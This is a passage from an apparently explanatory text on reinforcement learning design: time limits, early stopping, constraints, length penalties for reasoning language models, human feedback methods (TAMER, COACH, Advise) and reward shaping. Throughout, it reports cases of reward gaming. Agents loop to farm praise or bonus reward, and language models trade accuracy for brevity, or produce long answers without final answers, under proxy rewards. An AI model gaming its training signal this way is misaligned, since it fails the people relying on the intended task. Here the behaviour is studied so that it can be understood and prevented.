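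A time limit can also mislead the learning algorithm. Many algorithms *bootstrap*, meaning they estimate a state's value partly from their existing estimate for the next state. When an episode ends, they normally count all later rewards as zero. If the agent can't observe how much time is left, the same state sometimes leads to further rewards and sometimes to a sudden end, and the algorithm's estimate averages the two outcomes.

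*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move carries a penalty of 1, staying still carries none, and an episode lasts at most three steps. The best policy is to go to the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise to stay put. An agent that isn't told how much time is left makes the opposite mistake from quitting too soon. It always sets off for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time, because its value estimates for distant squares include goal rewards it can't reach in time.

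In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that sees only its position can't tell when that is, so the best it can do is never to jump, and more training or a better algorithm couldn't help.

The right fix depends on why the time limit exists. If the deadline is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's observations. This improved the performance and stability of a standard algorithm across many simulated control tasks, but it can also lead the agent to take more risks as the deadline approaches. A simulated hopping robot, for example, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because falling over no longer reduced its total reward.

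If the time limit exists only to restart training often, the algorithm should still bootstrap when time runs out, as though the run had continued. In the grid, the agent then heads for the goal worth 50, which is correct when there is no deadline. The hopping robot, trained this way on episodes of 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

### Stopping an episode that is going badly

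A fixed limit gives promising and hopeless runs the same amount of time. In *The Courage to Stop* (2025), Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduce LEAST, short for "learn to stop", which tries to tell them apart. They compare ordinary training to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already put into it. The comparison is loose, since an ordinary agent continues because it has no way to stop.

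LEAST stores the agent's value estimates from recent episodes. At each step of a new episode, it compares the current estimate with the median estimate at the same step in those episodes. If the current estimate is too low, it stops the episode and resets the environment. It also measures the error in the agent's estimates. A large error suggests that the situation is unfamiliar and the agent still has much to learn from it, so LEAST lowers the threshold and lets the episode continue. If many episodes stop early, it adds more randomness to the agent's actions, because an unchanged policy would probably get stuck in the same way again.

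Liu and colleagues first tested LEAST in mazes with long dead ends. As the mazes became longer, an ordinary agent's score fell to about 60 out of 100, while the score of an agent with LEAST stayed nearly level. Adding LEAST to three standard algorithms also sped up learning and raised final scores on four simulated robot tasks. Liu and colleagues had chosen tasks that two of those algorithms handled poorly, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks. On one task in which the agent learned from images, training was about 30 percent faster.

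The results also varied more from run to run and depended on the method's settings. With a simulated four-legged robot, the average score was 6,836 when LEAST started with a record of 250 episodes but only 4,718 when it started with 50. The score also fell when LEAST began stopping episodes too early in training.

Early stopping saves practice time, but it can't detect a wrong goal if it relies on the agent's own value estimates. In the original boat race, looping has a higher value than racing, so a rule like LEAST would let looping boats continue and tend to stop racing ones. Stopping can also change the goal if the algorithm treats a stopped run as a true ending, with zero value afterward. If each step carries a penalty, the agent would then have a reason to get itself stopped. Pardo and colleagues' second repair avoids this because it applies to any ending that the environment did not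 cause.

### Limiting a cost instead of pricing it

A step cost puts a price on time, and in the boat race only a narrow range of prices worked. A designer who knows how much delay is acceptable can set a limit instead. The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) trace to a 1999 work by Altman in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to

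maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the designer's limit. The cost could be the number of steps, the number of steps without progress or the number of collisions. As long as the average stays within the limit, the cost doesn't reduce the agent's return. If the boat has an average limit of 100 steps, racing returns 10 and crashing returns 0, so a boat that can finish has no reason to crash instead. With a step cost of 0.2, the order was reversed.

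The limit doesn't fix a reward that describes the wrong goal. A boat could satisfy the limit by looping for 100 steps and then crashing, for a return of 15. Because the limit applies to an average, some episodes can also run far over it if others end early.

Algorithms often enforce the limit with a price that they adjust during training. They maximise

return − λ(cost − d)

and raise λ when the average cost is above d or lower it when the average is below. The designer no longer has to guess the price. But while λ is too high, the agent faces the same incentive to quit as under an excessive step cost.

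The changing penalty also causes trouble for algorithms that learn from stored experience, because their learning targets keep shifting. Milosevic and colleagues propose shortening the agent's effective future instead. Each violation reduces a continuation probability α, which scales down the current reward and all later ones. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise the agent could reduce its losses by violating the constraint. On simulated safety tasks and muscle-driven walking models, it gave better trade-offs between return and violations than standard constrained methods. But it is an approximation and doesn't generally guarantee that the agent will stay within a chosen limit.

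### Length penalties in language models

Developers use the same methods to control how much a language model writes. A model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so each token is a step and a penalty for each token is a step cost. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) note in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* that reinforcement learning tends to make models write longer reasoning before they answer, which makes them more expensive to train and run.

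*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests the simplest penalty. The researchers gave a small model 1 point for each correct answer and subtracted 0.005 per token from every answer, right or wrong. After 50 training steps, its average answer to a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but its accuracy had fallen from 53.9 percent to 35.6 percent. The average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 because, at 0.005 per token, the shorter answers saved more points than the drop in accuracy lost.

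One fix is to penalize length only in correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a wrong answer a reward of 0, however short it is, and a correct one 1 minus a small penalty for its length. If the penalty stays below 1, giving up never earns more than an attempt that has some chance of success. Assuming that correct answers are about as long as the others, the figures above would give the original model a reward of about 0.33 and the shortened one about 0.30, so this rule would favor the longer answers.

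An experiment in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) supports this repair. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter answers than rewarding it in all answers. But according to *Think Dense, Not Long*, even this method often lowers accuracy in practice, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question.

A developer can also set a time limit by giving no reward to any answer that exceeds a fixed length. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied a limit of 4,000 tokens to a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The average length of the model's answers across five sets of maths and science problems fell by 69 percent, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five.

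At the start of training, the limit made rewards sparse again. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and on nearly half the questions all 16 earned nothing, mostly because they ran too long. The model learns from differences between attempts, so it learned nothing from those questions. The researchers left out questions on which all attempts failed or all succeeded, and made two other changes to the training algorithm. They argue that earlier work lost accuracy more because of poor training methods than because of simple penalties.

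That argument fits their results better than it fits the 0.005 penalty, which made the worse policy more rewarding. The models also started with very different output lengths, and one that writes thousands of tokens probably has more to cut than one that writes 78. The improved method cut a stronger model's average output length by 55 percent, but the model's score on a hard maths competition fell from 66.4 percent to 63.5 percent. It improved slightly on three of the other four tests.

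Some developers penalise overlong answers more heavily than wrong ones. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1, because about 10 percent of the model's outputs were excessively repetitive. This discourages repetition, but it also makes a quick wrong answer score higher than an unfinished attempt. If continuing would lead to either a correct answer or an overlong one, it scores better on average than a quick wrong answer only when the chance of success is above one half.

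Constraints are also used to train language models. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average number of tokens across all questions, so the model can use more on hard problems and fewer on easy ones. *Leash* (2025) raises the length penalty when the average is above the target and lowers it when the average is below. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead requires a minimum level of performance and reduces the length allowance while the model meets it. This suits a developer who knows what accuracy is acceptable but not how many tokens it takes.

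Shorter answers can be more accurate. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On a 2024 maths competition, one model scored 24.7 percent with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while a version trained without a penalty scored 19.5 percent with answers of more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker for another model, whose unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

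They also sampled many answers to each question and checked the most common one. Its accuracy kept improving as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Individual answers did worse because longer reasoning also made more of them differ from the most common one. The best penalty therefore depends on whether the developer will use one answer or take a vote among several.

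*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions that a model answered correctly between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. A uniform penalty per token doesn't adjust for how hard a question is or how long its correct answers tend to be.

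Rewarding length can do more damage than penalising it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward that favoured, among other features, longer answers. The average length rose from 107 words to 193, and accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent. Almost all of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a final answer in the required form dropped from 90 percent to 10.9 percent. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have reached its token limit before giving an answer. Retesting with a higher limit would distinguish the two, but the researchers left that for later work.

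## How is a person's live feedback turned into a training signal?

A person watching the agent can respond to what it does, whereas a designer sets a penalty on steps or tokens before training starts and applies it equally to every run. The person's response, called *evaluative feedback*, is usually a button press or a spoken "good" or "bad" about the agent's latest behaviour. The person doesn't need to know how to program, or even how to do the task, as long as they can tell good behaviour from bad.

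Feedback such as "good" can mean several things. Suppose a spectator presses "good" when the boat turns away from the lagoon. The press could be a reward, which the agent should try to collect as often as possible. It could mean that turning away was the right action in that spot, or only that the turn was better than what the boat usually does there. Each interpretation trains the agent differently. Early systems used such feedback directly as a reward, but later studies found it more efficient to treat it as information about the policy, according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018).

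### Predicting the trainer's feedback

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. It normally takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, and it receives no task reward.

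In the simplest version, the agent checks at every step whether the trainer has given any feedback h. If so, it calculates

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts its prediction to make the error smaller. If it predicted 0.2 for a turn and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and a step size of 0.1 raises the prediction to 0.28. Silence changes nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or may already be satisfied.

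The agent doesn't consider feedback it might receive later. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because a person who judges a move has already considered where it leads. An ordinary agent has to work out which of a hundred earlier actions earned a reward, whereas an attentive trainer responds within a second or so of the action being judged. The agent often doesn't need random exploration either. If the trainer keeps punishing one action, the agent eventually predicts better feedback for another and tries that instead.

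Reaction time complicates this in fast tasks. People need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, and by then the agent may have taken another action. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. In one experiment the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

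Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Knox and Stone's instructions allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. An earlier learning method had cleared 5 lines by that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

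Another 19 people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. On average, their agents did better than a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five episodes and about as well after that. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the algorithm. Trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. In both tasks, human feedback helped most at the start, and the quality of the trainer limited how well the agent could perform.

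These agents used linear models and hand-designed features. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to high-dimensional states by using a deep neural network to predict the feedback.

### Why praise can keep an agent from finishing

TAMER ignores future feedback, in effect using a discount factor of zero, and other researchers had also moved in that direction. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that projects using human feedback had often chosen discount factors such as 0.7 or 0.75, while values below 0.9 are rare when a program supplies the reward. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted for about 13 percent of its full value.

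Knox and Stone trace the pattern to people's bias towards giving more praise than blame when they teach. An agent that maximises long-run praise may therefore find a loop in which the total feedback is positive, which they call a *positive circuit*, and stay in it. If the episode ends at the goal, finishing the task also ends the praise. They had described this problem earlier in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

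Suppose an agent is one step from its goal, and the trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. Finishing returns 1. Stepping back and then forward again, forever, returns

(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ at 0.9, this is about 2.1, so the agent never finishes. With γ at 0.75, it is about 0.57, so finishing is better. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.82. The bicycle that rode in circles had the same problem, though its lopsided rewards came from a formula.

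The 2014 paper reports six experiments, four of them new user studies. As in TAMER, the agents learned to predict the trainer's feedback, but they could also use those predictions to plan ahead, with different discount factors. In tasks that ended at a goal, the results favoured agents that considered only immediate feedback. Knox and Stone then made the tasks continuing, so that the agent could keep earning rewards after reaching the goal. If the agent in the example went back to the start after each success and kept earning 1 per step, its return with γ at 0.9 would be 10, compared with 2.1 from the loop.

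With this change, agents that planned far ahead learned from human feedback. This could save the trainer work, because an agent that plans can find its own route once it has learned the goal, while a short-sighted one needs guidance on every kind of move. But the excess of praise still caused problems, even in continuing tasks, when the algorithm updated its estimates more often for states near the agent than for distant ones, which is hard to avoid in a large environment.

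### Rewards as messages

Psychologists and computer scientists, including Ho, Cushman and Littman, used positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn a net reward each time around, to find out what people intend when they reward a learner. In one of their examples, a dog owner wants Fido to follow a path to the house and gives him a biscuit for every step along it. If Fido wants as many biscuits as possible, he will walk back and forth and never go in, but if he takes each biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, he will learn the route.

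A teacher who expects the learner to maximise rewards should avoid creating such loops, or remove them once the learner exploits them. The owner could reward Fido only for entering the house, or punish steps backwards enough to cancel the biscuits. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people teach this way in three sets of experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. People judged separate actions by virtual dogs, taught a dog programmed to improve over time, and taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximised the feedback while others interpreted it. In all three sets, people strongly tended to use rewards to signal which actions were correct. Two experiments in an earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, suggested the same tendency.

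If feedback is a message, the learner should infer which behaviour the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues model this inference with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. The learner starts with a probability for each policy the teacher might want, then raises the probability of policies that would make the observed feedback likely. The calculation does not reward the learner for getting more praise.

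### Feedback as evidence about the right action

An algorithm called Advise had already applied a similar idea in 2013. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the trainer knows the best action in each state but that each "right" or "wrong" label reaches the agent correctly only with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received in a state minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal, judging by its own labels alone, is

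Cᐞ / (Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), where the raised triangle stands for the power Δ

If C is 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8 and two give about 0.94. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out and give 0.5.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that only one action in each state is best, so evidence against one action counts in favour of the others. The agent weights each action by C to the power of that action's Δ, multiplied by (1 − C) to the power of the sum of the other actions' Δs, and then scales the weights to add up to 1. A second algorithm learns from the task reward and estimates how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and scales the results to add up to 1 again.

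Suppose the boat is at the mouth of the lagoon and can either turn in or go straight. From the game's score, the agent has learned to give turning in a probability of 0.9. The trainer then marks turning in as "wrong" once. With C at 0.8, the feedback gives turning in a probability of 0.2 and going straight 0.8:

turn in: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

go straight: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

After scaling, turning in still has a probability of 0.69. Each "wrong" divides the odds of turning in by four, so a second one lowers the probability to 0.36 and makes going straight the more likely choice. If the score had already raised the probability to 0.999, the trainer would have to say "wrong" five times to reverse the preference. Feedback therefore has more effect if it comes before the agent strongly prefers the wrong goal.

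Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each agent by how much more reward it earned over 300 episodes than an agent that learned without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible. With a correct label for every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. An agent that received the same labels as a shaping reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55 percent of the labels were correct, the Pac-Man agent with the shaping reward did much worse than the agent without feedback, while the one with Advise did about the same. The shaping reward also produced loops. In Pac-Man, the agent sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near.

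Advise wasn't always the best method. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time, another method, which used feedback to bias the choice of action, scored 0.25 in Pac-Man, against 0.13 for Advise, though Advise did better in Frogger. Advise also needs an estimate of C, the probability that the teacher's feedback is right. If the true value is 0.8 but the designer enters 0.55, the agent makes almost no use of the feedback.

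The simulated teacher's errors were random, so they tended to cancel out as labels accumulated, but a real person's errors may not. In particular, a person's labels may not fit Advise's assumption that whether an action is right stays the same over time, regardless of how the agent is behaving.

### When "good" means "better than usual"

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. In the first two runs, the dog walked straight through the green squares for some people, took a safe but slow detour for others, and took the shortest safe route for the rest. In the third run, everyone saw the dog take the detour.

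All the participants therefore rated the same first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 among those whose dog had previously crossed the green squares, who saw the step as an improvement. It was −18.3 among those whose dog had always taken the detour and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the shortest route.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the current policy's average action in the same state:

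A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the state's value under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows that policy. Suppose three actions have expected returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the middle action's advantage is about −5. An action's advantage also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so a trainer whose feedback reflects the advantage can gradually stop. Researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although tiredness could also explain that.

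The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that has always taken the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the advantage is zero, yet the participants who trained this dog gave the lowest scores. They may have been judging the dog against the instructions as well as against its past behavior. The difference between their scores and those of the participants with the best dog was not statistically significant.

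MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, COACH changes them after each piece of feedback f by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

In this formula, Δ means a change, α sets the step size, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger change each time, which makes up for how seldom the trainer sees them.

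Many standard algorithms use the same rule but obtain f from a *critic*, a learned estimate of how much better or worse things went than expected. In COACH, f comes from the person instead. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might still be better. The trainer can't see the policy and has to judge it from the agent's behaviour.

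The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from camera images every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, they applied each feedback signal to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier. The signal also applied to actions before that, with less weight the older the action was. For ordinary praise or criticism, the weight halved in about half a second. For a stronger reward of 4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reinforce a whole sequence of actions at once.

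With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then gave the strong reward. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined several steps. It also tended to forget what it had learned with TAMER. After many quick rewards for staying still, TAMER predicted a high total reward for that action, so a single later reward fell below that prediction and reduced it. The robot then moved forward, even though the trainer had just praised it for staying still. Under COACH, any praise for an action makes the robot more likely to repeat it.

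This comparison is only suggestive because the trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. The delay setting also needs adjusting to the trainer and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applied COACH to deep learning, found a delay of just over a second suitable, rather than 0.2 seconds.

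*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses a variant called E-COACH under all three meanings of "good", with feedback that represents a reward, the correct policy or an advantage. For advantage feedback, the proof relies on the policy's own actions having an average advantage of zero in every state, so feedback on later actions adds nothing, on average, to the credit for an earlier one. This result applies to trainers who report the advantage exactly, which the people in the dog experiment did not do. A person's standards also shift as the agent improves, and Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the relation between how fast a training signal adapts and how stable the learner remains as still unresolved.

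### Telling the agent which way to change

All these methods leave the agent to work out what it should have done instead. *Relative feedback* gives it a direction, such as "more to the left", without requiring the trainer to know the exact action. An older algorithm, also named COACH but unrelated to MacGlashan's, used corrections of this kind. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes how the algorithm adjusts the policy directly and uses a model of past feedback to set the size of each correction. However, a person has to supply every correction.

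Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a neural network φ to take over from the person. It learns from a set of labelled actions and then proposes corrections in new situations. Starting from the agent's own choice, the program applies

new action = old action + φ(state, old action)

repeatedly until the action hardly changes or it reaches a limit on the number of corrections. During training, it guides the agent in this way in every other episode and stops after a set number. The agent still learns from the task reward alone, so the feedback can't create a positive circuit. For the same reason, it wouldn't correct a task reward that describes the wrong goal.

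Schiavi and colleagues tested the method on simulated billiards and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Neither task rewarded partial progress. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 relative labels cut the number of training steps by about a third, and five times as many good-or-bad labels were needed for the same speed-up. In the robot task, 350 to 500 relative labels were enough, compared with almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. Only 50 to 100 demonstrations of the correct action were needed, probably because walking towards the goal was nearly always a good strategy.

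A program supplied the labels in these comparisons, and its labelling rule may have favoured relative feedback. In the robot task, it labelled an action good only if its direction was within 20 degrees of the correct one. Only about one in nine random actions would qualify, and the agent would learn little from the rest. The researchers chose that margin because it gave the best results, but a person who praised improvements, as in the dog experiment, might convey more with the same two buttons. The comparison therefore shows that a direction carries more information than a verdict based on a fixed standard, but it doesn't show how a direction compares with feedback that depends on the agent's progress.

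The researchers also gave 500 labels themselves, each either "already optimal", "clockwise" or "counterclockwise". This took less than 40 minutes, or under 5 seconds per label. They trained a policy in simulation with these labels and put it on a real robot, which got through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

Relative feedback worked best for small corrections. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated a trained robot's distance sensor readings by 15 degrees, the robot's success rate fell from 93 percent to 72 percent, and 500 labels raised it to 82 percent. In a building with narrow corridors and doorways, the robot succeeded 68 percent of the time without feedback. Allowing the learned corrections to turn it in any direction lowered its success rate to 61 percent and raised its collision rate from 4 percent to 21 percent. A route-planning program with the same freedom succeeded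 93 percent of the time, so better corrections were possible, but the network hadn't learned them from the labels.

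## How can human feedback be combined with an existing reward?

A TAMER agent learns only from its trainer's feedback. When a task also has a programmed reward, the designer has to choose between two uses for the feedback, because a method that suits one will usually defeat the other. If the feedback is meant to help the agent learn the stated task faster, the task reward should determine the agent's final behaviour, and the feedback should lose its influence by the end of training. If the feedback is meant to correct a task reward that describes the wrong goal, it has to keep its influence, because otherwise the agent will return to whatever the task reward favours.

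### Where the feedback enters

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, pursued the first aim. They regarded the task reward as flawless but uninformative, and human feedback as the opposite. They first trained a TAMER agent, then passed its learned prediction of the trainer's feedback, Ĥ, to an ordinary learner that estimates the return Q(s, a) of each action. They tried eight ways of using the prediction. Four worked well enough that Knox and Stone (2012) studied them again in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. In each of these four, the weight β sets how much the feedback counts.

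| Method | How the agent uses the prediction |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Trains on R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) instead of the task reward R(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | Replaces Q with Q + βĤ both when choosing actions and when updating its estimates |
| Action biasing | Chooses the action with the highest Q + βĤ, but updates Q from the task reward alone |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual |

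Suppose the boat, at the mouth of the lagoon, estimates a return of 10 for going straight and 12 for turning in, and predicts feedback of 1 and −1. Action biasing adds β times the predicted feedback to each estimate only when the boat chooses an action. With β at 2, the totals are 12 and 10, so the boat goes straight. The estimates themselves stay at 10 and 12, so when β falls to 0.5, the totals become 10.5 and 11.5 and the boat turns in. Under reward shaping, the feedback becomes part of the return. With β at 2, twenty steps with predicted feedback of 1 add 40 to the return, which the agent has to unlearn as β shrinks.

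The 2010 study used Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, and feedback models from two of 19 trainers, the best one and a typical one. In the methods with a fading weight β, the weight fell by 2 percent after every episode. Action biasing earned the most reward over 500 episodes with both models, and control sharing came second. Knox and Stone also tried setting each state's potential to the highest feedback predicted for any action in that state, but this had little effect. They suggest that feedback mostly conveys which action is better in a given state and hardly conveys which state is better, though the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which uses only the information about actions.

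The learner did best on its own when its starting estimates of each action's value were high, but nearly all the combined methods did better with low ones. Designers often set these estimates too high on purpose, so that the agent tries every action and learns which ones are worse than estimated. But if feedback steers the agent towards good actions, the agent lowers its estimates of those first, and the untried bad actions look better by comparison.

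In 2012, Knox and Stone added a second task, in which the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both the ordinary learner and the TAMER agent, and Q augmentation did too, by a smaller margin. Reward shaping made no significant difference even at the best β they tried. Action biasing and control sharing, which affect only the choice of action, were also the least harmed by a badly chosen β. Knox and Stone conclude that the more directly feedback guides action, and the less it alters the agent's value estimates, the more it helps. The evidence comes from two small tasks, one learning algorithm and three feedback models, one of them trained by an author.

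Fading the weight with every episode makes sense only if the person has finished teaching. To let a trainer step in at any time, Knox and Stone made β rise in situations similar to those the trainer had recently judged, and decay while the trainer gave no feedback. One of them then trained agents in sessions of about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for the pole. The average results were all better than the learner's alone, but three runs per condition were too few for the differences to reach statistical significance. Feedback helped most when it started at the beginning, but later feedback still built on what the agent had learned. Over the same number of episodes from the start of teaching, agents with prior experience did better than new ones in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth.

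### When the trainer makes mistakes

Action biasing and control sharing apply feedback immediately, including its errors. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared the same four methods using a simulated trainer with adjustable accuracy. In one test, the trainer labeled every step of a small Pac-Man game, and 55 percent of the labels were correct. Action biasing and control sharing still did better than reward shaping and Q augmentation, which only matched a learner without feedback.

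The pole-balancing task has only two actions, so a trainer who is right half the time conveys no information. When the learner received labels this unreliable on every step, all four methods did much worse than learning without feedback, and control sharing never settled on a policy. When accuracy rose to 51 percent, reward shaping did slightly better than learning without feedback. Yu and colleagues conclude that the usual ranking of the methods reverses when feedback is unreliable enough. Under reward shaping, a wrong label changes an estimate that the task reward can later correct, as long as the label's value is small. When they raised that value from 10 to 100, in a task that gives a reward of 1 per step, reward shaping and Q augmentation did much worse, even though the trainer made few errors.

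They also recruited ten volunteers, who each completed five training runs lasting an hour or more. In Pac-Man, the action methods again did better than the other two. In the pole task, no method did much better than learning without feedback, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the mental strain of judging continuous motion.

In Pac-Man, agents taught by the volunteers did better than those taught by the simulated trainer. The simulated trainer was programmed with one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, even moves that belonged to another winning strategy. A person could approve of several strategies, including one that briefly moved towards the ghost to reach food sooner. Simulated feedback can therefore be less useful than real feedback even when its nominal accuracy is perfect.

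Since no method was best everywhere, Yu and colleagues built an agent that picks one of the four before each episode, favouring those that have recently earned more task reward. When the volunteers gave the feedback, this agent outperformed all the others in Pac-Man. But it relies on the task reward being right. If that reward favours looping in the lagoon, the agent will learn to pick whichever method does least to stop the looping.

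### Potentials that change during training

Another way to protect the stated task is to put the feedback into the reward in potential form, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Q augmentation is already close to this. An ordinary learner adjusts its estimates by the error R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Replacing Q with Q + βĤ adds

γβĤ(s′, a′) − βĤ(s, a)

to that error, which is a shaping reward with the potential βĤ. This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it shifts the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts. The agent has to add the potential back before it compares them, and Q augmentation does so.

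Live feedback also makes the potential change as training goes on. Earlier proofs had assumed a fixed one, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out. Their extension attaches a time to each potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent enters it, and the trainer's next comment raises that to 8. The program must still subtract 5 when the agent leaves. If it subtracted 8, the terms would no longer cancel, and the agent would lose 3 because of the comment alone.

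People rarely think in potentials, though. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, and the agent then repeats it, the undiscounted shaping reward for the first move is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice does not encourage that move. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives this example and proposes letting the expert write the advice as an ordinary reward, A(s, a), and having the program find a suitable potential.

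Their program learns Φ as a value function, with the negative of the advice as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The shaping reward therefore equals the advice on average, while keeping the form of a potential difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this shifts the optimal action values only by the initial potential Φ₀. If Φ starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, and the agent can use its estimates as they are.

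They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid, where the advice favoured moving right or down towards the goal. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse with practice because it found a loop that let it collect the bonus repeatedly. With the learned potential, the agent learned faster than without advice. The method also beat the alternatives they tried on the pole task.

### The flaw, and advice that fades

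In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that the guarantee was wrong because it relied on summing the shaping rewards from the first step of training. That sum leaves −Φ₀, but a sum from a later step t leaves −Φₜ, the potential at that step. The agent makes nearly all its decisions after the first step, when Φ is no longer zero.

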